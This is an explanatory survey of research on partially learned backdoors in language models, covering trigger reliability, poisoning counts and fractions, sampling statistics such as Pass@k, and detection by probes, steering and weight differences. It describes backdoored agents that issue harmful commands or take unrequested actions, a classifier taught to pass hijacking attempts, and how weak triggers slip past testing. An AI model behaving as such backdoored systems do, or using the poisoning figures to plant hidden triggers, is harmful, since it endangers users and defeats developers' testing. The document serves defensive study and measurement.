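# Partially learned backdoors in AI models: unreliable triggers, their internal traces and their detection

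## Backdoors, triggers and how they are measured

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour learned in training that should appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless example. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with openly available weights, in ways that could make it answer in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and in English otherwise. Some of the trained models switch to German on only some of the prompts that mention Michael, so a user who gives that name and asks for a short story may get it in either language.

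Most research on backdoors studies ones that work nearly every time. A partially learned trigger is harder to identify because it sets off the behaviour well above the background rate but well short of always. For example, if a certain name makes a model answer in German on only one triggered prompt in ten, a tester who tries ten prompts with the correct name has about a 35% chance of seeing no German at all. English answers therefore don't show that the model has no backdoor. Missing a backdoor matters little if the model only switches to German, but it matters more if the model writes insecure code or complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

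### How a backdoor gets into a model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an introductory example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore any wrong guess in the user's question. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says it might be Quito, the model should answer Lima. When the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the same question, the backdoored version agrees with the user that the capital is Quito. Its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find it.

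Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of backdoor detection, write the same idea as a rule with two branches. Call the input x, the output y and the trigger T. The model then draws its output from

- p_t(y | x) if T is in x,
- p_b(y | x) if it is not,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour. Both are probability distributions, and nothing in the rule requires p_t to produce German every time. It can put 40% of its weight on German answers and the rest on ordinary English ones.

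A trigger can be a word or some other feature of the input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists several triggers that researchers have tried on large language models (LLMs), including sentence structure, writing style, punctuation and mentions of events after the model's release. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a small white patch in one corner of the picture.

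Backdoors usually enter a model through its training data. A poisoned example contains the trigger and an output that teaches the model the unwanted behaviour, while a clean example contains neither. An attacker might plant poisoned text on public web pages that a developer later collects, or a developer might include bad data by accident. Researchers poison training data deliberately to create backdoors they can study. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of all training examples. Either can change without the other. For example, 500 poisoned examples make up 5% of a training set of 10,000 but 0.05% of a training set of a million.

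Poisoned data can enter at more than one stage of training, including pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns mostly by predicting what comes next in a very large body of general text, which runs to trillions of words for the biggest systems. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more specific collection, such as questions paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

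That is expensive for a large model, and many experiments use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W = W₀ + BA

LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, BA, multiplied by a scaling constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The 16 is called the rank. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step, and any later difference comes from BA. *LoRA Without Regret*,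 an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning on small to medium datasets but falls behind when the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. Clarke's German-speaking models are mostly LoRA models, so findings about them may not carry over to pretraining.

### Counting what the model does

To find out how well a backdoor works, a tester samples responses and counts. Souly and colleagues use three measures.

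The firing rate, which papers call the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of sampled responses to triggered inputs that show the behaviour. In the German case, Clarke and colleagues ask the model ten everyday questions, including a request for a short story and a question about its favourite colour. They ask each question five times with the name Michael in the prompt, and a separate language classifier decides which of the fifty answers are in German. If twenty are, the firing rate is 40%. With only fifty answers, a measured 40% is consistent with a true rate from about 28% to 54%. That range assumes the answers are independent, which five replies to the same question may not be.

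Clean accuracy is the share of responses to inputs *without* the trigger that do not show the behaviour. The result can depend on which inputs are tested. Clarke and colleagues repeat their questions with no name, with two names from the clean training examples (James and Alice), and with two names absent from training (Charlie and Diana). A model that answered Diana in German would have learned something closer to "unfamiliar name, so German" than to "Michael, so German". Khilar uses the term differently, for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers *correctly*. A clean accuracy of 88% in that sense may only reflect poor knowledge of geography. In the first sense, which Souly and colleagues use, it would mean that the hidden behaviour appears on 12% of ordinary inputs.

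Near-trigger accuracy is the share of responses to look-alike triggers in which the behaviour does not appear. For the trigger Michael, look-alikes might be Michelle or Mikhail. Clarke and colleagues did not test such names in the German experiment, so it has no near-trigger figure; Diana is a different name but is not similar to Michael. The measure is needed because training can attach the behaviour to a fragment of the trigger or to a whole family of similar strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues check for this by keeping only a few randomly chosen tokens (the word pieces in which a language model reads text) from the trigger and testing whether they still trigger the behaviour. Khilar adds decoys to the training data, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers.

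This table uses invented figures to show how the three measures relate for a saturated backdoor (one that fires on nearly every triggered input), a partial one and a failed one.

| Backdoor | Firing rate | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| Partially learned | 40% | 99% | 90% |
| Failed | 1% | 99% | 99% |

Clean accuracy does not distinguish these models. The failed backdoor has the highest near-trigger accuracy, but only because its model hardly ever answers in German (1% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it). The saturated and partial backdoors both have a near-trigger accuracy of 90%, but the saturated one is more precise. Look-alike triggers set it off about a tenth as often as the real trigger does (10% against 98%), compared with a quarter as often for the partial one (10% against 40%). A weak trigger may therefore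 have high near-trigger accuracy only because the model produces little of the backdoor behaviour in the first place.

Some behaviours are hard to count this way. A model may sometimes name the owl as its favourite animal, for example, even without a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues therefore measure how much owl answers on triggered prompts have risen since before training, then subtract the average rise for other names. Souly and colleagues report no firing rate for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. They measure how much the trigger raises perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, which can't be meaningfully converted into a firing rate. They count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

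### Looking inside

All of these measures require the tester to know the trigger. Defenders usually don't, which gives them a reason to examine the model's internals for a measurable difference left by the backdoor training. Such a difference might be called an internal trace.

One place to look for a backdoor is the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Khilar subtracts a trusted original model's weight matrices from the suspect model's. The difference is exactly what fine-tuning changed, for both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

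The other place is the activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while processing a particular input. They therefore differ from prompt to prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes their main channel in a transformer, the standard design of language models. This channel is the residual stream, the representation passed from layer to layer. At a given layer and position in the text, an activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

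*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the simplest way to find a direction in activation space, which is to run two groups of prompts through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that prompts with the trigger averaged (3, 1) and prompts without it (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), and the second number would carry no information about the trigger. However, a clean model also represents the difference between the names Michael and Alice, since they are different words. The difference counts as a trigger direction only if the backdoor causes it, and showing that requires a comparison with the model before poisoning, or with other names.

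*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines a probe as a small classifier trained on the frozen activations of a larger model. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean that the trigger is present, and a low total that it is absent. Partial triggers make it unclear whether a probe should detect the trigger or the behaviour. When Michael gets an answer in English, the trigger was present but the behaviour was not, so a probe for the trigger and a probe for the behaviour need opposite labels for the same prompt. A probe's success also does not prove that the model *uses* the information it detects. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information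 in a network.

Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUC measures only the ranking. Raising an alarm also requires a threshold, normally chosen using examples whose status is already known, a step called calibration. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 would catch one of the three triggered prompts, and a threshold of 0.35 would catch all three but also raise one false alarm.

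Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. As the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, and the later layers compute from the altered activation. If adding the supposed trigger direction while the model processes Alice's prompt produces German, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot provide. A null result is weaker evidence, because the direction or the strength may have been wrong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that steering is fragile and very sensitive to the strength chosen.

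Defenders use these tools in two ways. A model scanner checks whether a model contains a backdoor. An input monitor runs alongside a model in use and checks whether the current input has triggered a backdoor.

### What is unclear about partial triggers

The amount of poisoned training data, the firing rate and the strength of the internal trace are separate quantities that are easily confused. Backdoors in two models trained on the same number of poisoned examples may fire at very different rates. A model could represent its trigger clearly even though the backdoor rarely fires, or the backdoor could fire often through internal changes too scattered for a linear probe to detect. Experiments are needed to establish whether such cases occur.

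One open question is whether a trigger's reliability depends on the number of poisoned examples, the clean data around them, the size of the model, later training, or some mixture of these. Another is whether a trigger that fires 40% of the time has a clear representation inside the model, a direction much like that of a saturated backdoor, or only a faint or muddled version of one. This matters for defence because researchers mostly build and calibrate their detectors on backdoors that fire reliably, and those detectors may miss backdoors that fire only some of the time.

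## What it means for a trigger to fire unreliably

A firing rate is an average, so models that behave quite differently can have the same one. In the earlier example, 20 of the 50 answers to ten questions mentioning Michael were in German. Every question might have got two German answers and three English ones, or four questions might have got German every time and the other six never. The firing rate is 40% either way, but only in the first case can a user who gets an English answer get a German one by asking the same question again.

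The same figure can also be an average over several training runs, some of which learned the trigger well and some hardly at all. Or the model may show the behaviour in an altered form, such as an answer that starts in German and drifts into English, which a scorer has to count as one language or the other. Clarke and colleagues report a German rate of 72.0% for Qwen3-8B in one setting. That rate is an average over ten questions, repeated answers and three training runs, so it could reflect almost any mixture of these cases.

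### Luck, prompts and training runs

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and the software around it draws one, so chance can decide whether a trigger fires. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after a triggered prompt the model gives 40% to a German opening word and 60% to an English one, and that the first word settles the language. With the same weights, the backdoor fires 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 31% of the time at temperature 0.5, where the squared probabilities are 0.16 and 0.36 before rescaling. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, it never fires, but it would always fire if the two percentages were swapped.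 *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe what a piece of code does, therefore treats temperature as a separate factor, along with top-k sampling, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens.

With greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a trigger that works only part of the time must work on some prompts and fail on others. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor makes the model label hijacking attempts as harmless when a certain phrase comes first. With 22 poisoned examples in the training data and greedy decoding for all answers, the trigger worked on an average of 68.9% of 60 test prompts.

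Particular prompts also seem to account for the rare cases in which a backdoor fires *without* its trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 untriggered prompts each. Fifty-nine of them never produced the hidden behaviour, and none produced it more than five times. These accidental firings occurred on only 20 prompts, six of which set off more than one model. That overlap would be unlikely if the firings were spread evenly at random across the prompts. Most of the recurring prompts asked the model to transform some input, for instance by decoding a cipher.

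Training runs that follow the same recipe can also give different results if they use different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. Lelle's three runs with 22 poisoned examples had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Lelle's explanation is that some random draws of 22 examples taught the trigger well and others did not. That may be right, but the seed also set the starting weights of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered.

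The average firing rate over several training runs may not be close to the rate in any one of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found a mean firing rate of 10.9% for one trigger. The lowest rate was 1.5% and the highest was 25.7%, so the third was at about 5.5%. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of a single run, and the mean is a poor guide to how often the trigger will fire in that model.

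### Weak from the start, worn down, or random by design

A partially learned trigger is one that training never made reliable. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), for example, a trigger made of 100 random tokens fired 8.4% of the time, while a meaningful trigger given the same share of poisoned data fired 98.2% of the time. Later training on clean data can also erode a reliable trigger until it fires at a similarly low rate. The final firing rate doesn't show which of these happened, but testing copies of the model saved earlier in training would, since an eroded trigger fires often in those copies and a partially learned one does not.

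Some backdoors are designed to fire at random. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor with no trigger in the input. It relies on dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and it fires when certain target neurons are all off at once. If each of N target neurons has a chance r of being off, the chance that all of them are off is r^N, so two neurons at 10% each give 1%. The low firing rate is intended, and the firing is random only to outsiders, because a designer who tracks the model's inputs can predict when it will happen.

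A backdoor that depends only on dropout has the same chance of firing on every input, so a tester learns as much from repeating one prompt as from trying new ones. With a partially learned trigger, repeating one prompt is often less informative, and the figures from Hu and colleagues show by how much.

### A worked example: 1.8% of samples, 10.5% of prompts

Hu and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text that included some poison, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a terminal. The poison is meant to make the agents issue a harmful command when a trigger appears. One trigger is a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. To test it, the researchers put the string into 1,000 everyday requests and sampled 32 responses to each at temperature 0.7.

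They report two success rates from these 32,000 responses. Pass@1 is the firing rate. Pass@32 is the share of *prompts* for which at least one of the 32 responses contains the command. After the last stage of training, the largest model (4 billion parameters) has a mean Pass@1 of 1.8% and a mean Pass@32 of 10.5% over three runs. Pass@32 was only 13.1% after the first round of fine-tuning, so the agent's backdoor was already unreliable before later training.

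Are the two rates what one would expect if every prompt had the same chance of firing? Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the formula for a single prompt that succeeds with probability p on each try. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.018 and k = 32, this gives 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%, but the trigger fired on only 10.5% of prompts. It must therefore fire mainly on a small share of prompts, and very rarely or never on most of the others.

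Both figures are averages over three different runs. Raising the chance of firing from 2% to 4% less than doubles the share of prompts that fire at least once, so putting an average into the formula gives too high an answer. The lowest Pass@1 of the three was 0.2% and the highest 4.0%, so the middle one must have been about 1.2%. If all prompts were alike within each run, the three values of Pass@32 would be roughly 6%, 32% and 73%. Their mean is 37%, compared with the 44% that the formula gives for the average Pass@1, so averaging explains only a little of the gap.

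A single run avoids the problem altogether, and Hu and colleagues give both figures for one.

| 4B model, rare-string trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 if all prompts were alike | Pass@32 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three runs | 1.8% | 44%, or 37% worked out run by run | 10.5% |
| One run | 3.96% | 73% | 20.0% |

In that run, about 1,270 of the 32,000 responses contained the command, and all of them came from 200 of the 1,000 prompts. On those 200, the trigger fired in about a fifth of samples on average. This is a mixture of the cases in the German example, because firing depends heavily on which prompt the agent gets, and chance still plays a large part on the prompts where the trigger can fire.

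A prompt that doesn't fire in 32 samples may still be able to fire. One with a 2% chance per sample has about a 52% chance of not firing in any of them. But such prompts can't make up most of the 800 that never fired, because about one would have fired for every one that didn't, and only 200 prompts fired at all. Firing rates also varied between prompts for the much stronger trigger that the same researchers tested on the 4B model. It fired on 50.9% of samples, but about 7% of prompts never fired in 32 tries. If all prompts had the same firing rate, practically every prompt would have fired at least once.

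The same arithmetic appears in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into complying with requests it should refuse. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across prompts. This is a curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The share of prompts that have succeeded at least once after N tries is then approximately 1 − cN^(−α), where c is a constant, so extra tries add little when α is small. Fitting this curve to the single run in the table gives an α of about 0.07. With that fit, roughly three quarters of the prompts would have less than a 1% chance of firing on any one sample, and even after 1,000 samples of each prompt, only about 36% would ever have fired. A curve with two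 parameters can always fit two observations, so this example illustrates how slowly the share grows with repeated sampling but does not test the curve.

Pass@1 and Pass@32 therefore should not be compared with each other, although papers call both an attack success rate. The headline figure for Hu and colleagues' stronger trigger, roughly 92%, is a Pass@32. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to this kind of comparison in jailbreak research and show how much the two measures can differ. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models under many settings. The average success of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more prompts went from almost no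 chance of success to a small one. The number of attempts can also change which method ranks higher. Feng and colleagues found a jailbreak method that did worse than another on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but better by the fifteenth.

### How many prompts a tester needs

Now take a tester who knows the trigger and wants a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. If the tester uses a new prompt each time, drawn at random from the same kind of requests, each try succeeds with probability p, and the number of tries n has to satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. That means

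n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. At 1.8% the answer is 165 prompts. At 3.96%, the rate of the single run above, it is 75. For the weakest of the three runs, at about 0.2%, it is close to 1,500, so a tester who planned for the average run and got that one would probably see nothing.

This calculation depends on using a new prompt for each try. In the single run, trying 32 different prompts once each would give a 73% chance of seeing the behaviour, while trying one random prompt 32 times would give a 20% chance, which is what Pass@32 measures. With 32 samples per prompt, a tester would need 14 prompts, or 448 responses, to reach the 95% chance that 75 single tries provide, because the extra samples go to prompts that would never fire.

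*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an extreme case from a search that did not rely on knowing the trigger. The testers ran each of 20 prompts ten times on each of six backdoored models. Only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs set off a backdoor, and it did so all ten times, so running each prompt once would have found it too. Feeding each response back in as the next input set off backdoors in 23 pairs, but seven of the 20 prompts never set off a backdoor in any model by either method.

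Once a trigger has fired on a prompt, sampling that prompt again shows whether it fires every time or only sometimes. A sensible test of a weak trigger would therefore sample many prompts once each, then resample those on which the trigger fired. To judge a training recipe rather than one model, the test would also need several training runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a sampled response to a prompt shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific piece of text, a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this chance directly instead of sampling. The calculation can reveal a one-in-ten-thousand chance that no reasonable number of samples would reveal. It works less well for behaviours that can take many forms, such as answering in German, because any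 one German sentence is very unlikely even when a German answer is likely.

These calculations all assume that the tester knows the exact trigger. This seems to matter more for weak triggers than for strong ones. In a Lelle model trained on 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase fired on 53% of test prompts and closely related phrases on 26%. With 25 examples, the exact phrase fired on 100% and related phrases on 92%. A tester who had only a closely related phrase would need about ten prompts instead of four for the weaker model, but would hardly notice the difference for the stronger one.

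### What counts as firing

A firing rate also depends on the rule for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. Hu and colleagues count a response only if it contains the whole harmful command, allowing for different options within it. Using another language model as a judge, they estimate that 93.7% of the rare-string commands they counted would have worked if run as written. Their figures therefore leave out partial commands and include a few complete ones that would have failed, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a behaviour with such a definite form.

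Strict matching does much worse when the behaviour can be reworded. A replication of one backdoor-removal experiment used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that refuses any request containing the trigger, nearly always with the words "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The attempted repair switched off 32 of the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. The firing rate on 256 new prompts fell from 99.6% to 65.2% when only the exact wording counted, but the model still refused about 99% of the time when every kind of refusal counted. In 58 of the 256 responses, it used some variation of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

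Exact matching can make a backdoor look removed when it isn't, and it can also make a thoroughly learned trigger look partially learned. If a backdoor makes a model refuse every triggered request, but half the refusals use different words from the expected ones, exact matching gives a firing rate of 50% even though the trigger worked every time.

One alternative is to measure how far the trigger lowers the share of good answers:

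1 − (share of good answers with the trigger / share expected without it).

A second repair method, tested on the same model, subtracts a direction associated with the backdoor from the activations. After this repair, the model gave good answers on 30.5% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.6%. The alternative measure puts the backdoor's remaining effect at 1 − 0.305/0.656, or about 54%, so the repair removed about 46%. Exact matching gave a reduction of 95% and also identified the wrong layer of the model as the best place to intervene. However, the alternative measure counts every bad answer as an effect of the backdoor, including those caused by damage from the repair.

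Looser scoring brings false alarms, and these are a particular nuisance when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is now the true rate, TPR is the share of real cases that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of innocent responses that it wrongly counts. Take a trigger that truly fires 1.8% of the time and a judge that recognises 90% of real cases and wrongly counts 2% of the rest. The measured rate is 3.6%, twice the truth, and more than half of the "successes" are mistakes. For a backdoor that fires 98% of the time the same judge would report about 88%, which is wrong too but would mislead nobody about whether there is a backdoor. The judge in the replication was right on about 95% of a hand-checked sample. That is good enough to tell 65% from 99% and much too coarse for a rate of 1.8%.

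Running the same scorer on prompts without the trigger, and on a model without the backdoor, gives the background rate. Hu and colleagues did both. Their unpoisoned models never produced the command, and their poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to matched requests without the trigger, so a rate of 1.8% is well above the background.

### Whether a trigger that seldom fires matters

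A sceptic could argue that a trigger that works 1.8% of the time isn't worth worrying about. An attacker can't rely on it, nearly everyone who comes across it will see normal behaviour, and a developer with limited time would do better to look for backdoors that work reliably. Lelle notes that the occasional effects of a weak backdoor could be mistaken for ordinary model error, and models already make many such errors.

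Hu and colleagues reply that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. They give this as their reason for reporting Pass@32. Jones and colleagues put the general point as a formula. If n requests have chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a trigger has an average 1.8% chance of firing per request, there is about an 84% chance that it will fire at least once in a hundred different triggered requests. Jones and colleagues point out that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear in use.

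The reply is strong for some backdoors and weak for others, because it depends on three conditions. First, the trigger must come up often. A common first name will, but a rare string won't unless somebody plants it. Second, the requests must vary. An agent that runs the same job every night may be stuck with a prompt on which the trigger doesn't fire, and a thousand runs then add very little to the chance of a firing. Third, a single firing must do real damage, as one harmful command can. Frequent use also gives defenders more chances to notice something odd, but this helps little if the first firing does the damage.

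A low firing rate may also rise with further training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that a planted behaviour could become common after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, when the behaviour happened to earn more reward. Before that training, it had appeared in at most 0.2% of responses.

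## How many poisoned examples a reliable trigger takes

More poison usually makes a trigger more reliable, but it isn't obvious whether the firing rate depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned examples. If it depends on the fraction, a developer who trains on a hundred times as much clean text forces an attacker to supply a hundred times as much poison to get the same firing rate. The extra clean text gives no such protection if the rate depends on the number. Earlier studies of pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, whatever the size of the model.

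### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models in total.

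At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M-parameter models and 0.00016% for the 13B models, a roughly twentyfold smaller share.

Model size and clean data grew together in most of these runs, so larger models may have offset the dilution by learning more from each document. The runs on half and double the usual text are a better test because they hold model size fixed. In charts of these runs published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the 600M models began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether they were trained on the smallest amount of clean text or four times as much.

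"Worked" here means that the trigger raised perplexity by an average of more than 50 over 300 test prompts. If a full burst of gibberish raises perplexity by 500, a trigger that caused one on a tenth of the prompts and did nothing on the rest would reach an average of 50. All the models trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with rises of more than 200, but the 600M models reached only about 240, while the larger ones reached roughly 400 to 500. The trigger in the 600M models may have fired on about half the prompts, or it may have fired on all of them and produced milder gibberish, and the average rise in perplexity can't distinguish between these cases.

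The attack with 100 poisoned documents also failed only narrowly. In the runs with more poison, the 7B and 13B models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 ended just before gibberish output starts to rise.

### The same question with firing rates

Souly and colleagues measured how often a trigger worked using a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They started from a published copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its pretraining, and continued the pretraining on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. How often the backdoor fired depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and their share of the data made little difference. The model rarely switched to German when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

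They also gave the same dose of poison to copies of the model saved 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run. In all three, the trigger worked at a high rate after four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples each. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights.) The last copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but needed no more poison than the first.

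In fine-tuning, the firing rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and compared the medians of five runs per setting. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

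To put a size on the remaining effect of clean data, they searched for formulas that fit the results. For Llama they found

firing rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where β is the poison count and n the number of training examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and the rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%. It gets halfway there at about 15 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and at about 19 when n is 100,000. If only the fraction mattered, the second number would be about 1,500.

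In the Llama experiment, the researchers increased the clean data by adding ordinary questions and answers, but always matched the number of refusals of harmful requests to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that *unrelated* clean data hardly dilutes poison. This result doesn't extend to clean examples related to the trigger or the behaviour, some of which can even strengthen a backdoor.

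### Varying the two amounts separately

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, each time on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor makes the agent take an extra action that nobody asked for. They count it as installed if it fires on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

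They also report no steady trend when the runs are grouped by poison fraction, but this is an overstatement. Only 2 of the 47 runs with fractions below 25% reached the 90% mark, compared with 21 of the 24 above 55%. The trend reverses only in the middle, where 22 of 48 runs succeeded at fractions of 25–35% and 6 of 17 at 35–45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some trend was bound to appear because runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have higher fractions. The lack of any success below 750 poisoned examples is much better evidence that the count matters.

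A high firing rate also does not always mean that the model has learned to respond only to the trigger. In the successful runs with only 795 clean conversations, the typical model also took the extra action on 94% of requests without the trigger. It had learned the behaviour from the poisoned examples, but had too few clean examples to learn when to leave it out.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart to the constant count, in which the poison fraction π still matters. The trigger strength needed to reach a set firing rate grows as π^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) in a simple network that learns its own features. Cutting the poison fraction by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong in the linear model and 10 times as strong in the network.

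The evidence supports the claim that, for a given behaviour and training recipe, the required number of poisoned examples changes little as unrelated clean data grows, but not that 250, or any other count, applies to every behaviour and recipe. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is more than 200 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of Souly's documents contain. But their rare-string trigger fired on only 1.8% of samples from the largest model. Their models had to issue a particular command after several rounds of later training, which is evidently harder to learn than producing gibberish.

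### Inside the transition zone

Lelle's prompt-labelling model, trained on 546 clean examples plus the poisoned ones, provides the most detailed data on how a trigger becomes reliable as poisoned examples are added. In single runs with 0, 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, the trigger fired on at most one of the 60 test prompts. With 25 and with 50, it fired on all of them. These six runs suggest that the trigger becomes reliable somewhere between 10 and 25 poisoned examples, so Lelle trained three models at each count from 15 to 24.

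| Poisoned examples | Mean firing rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The trigger becomes reliable gradually as the number of poisoned examples increases. Models trained on the same number mostly perform similarly at the low and high ends of the range, and differ most from 20 to 22 examples. The dip in reliability at 22 is well within that variation.

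The individual models behind these averages must have learned the trigger only partially. If every run had learned it either fully or not at all, an average of about a third across three runs would require one run at 100% and two at 0%, which gives a standard deviation of at least 47 points. The standard deviation at 15 examples was 8.6 points.

The position of the zone depends on the set-up. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger fired on 100% of prompts when the LoRA matrices had rank 16 but on an average of 52.8% when they had rank 8. A different trigger phrase reached 79.4% with 25 examples, and a larger model needed fewer examples. Counts from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies repeat their data a different number of times. Lelle's training ran for up to 200 steps of 16 examples, enough to go through the data between five and six times, so a model trained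 on data with 22 poisoned examples encountered poison over 120 times. Pallakonda's agents went through their data twice, and Souly's fine-tuned models went through theirs once.

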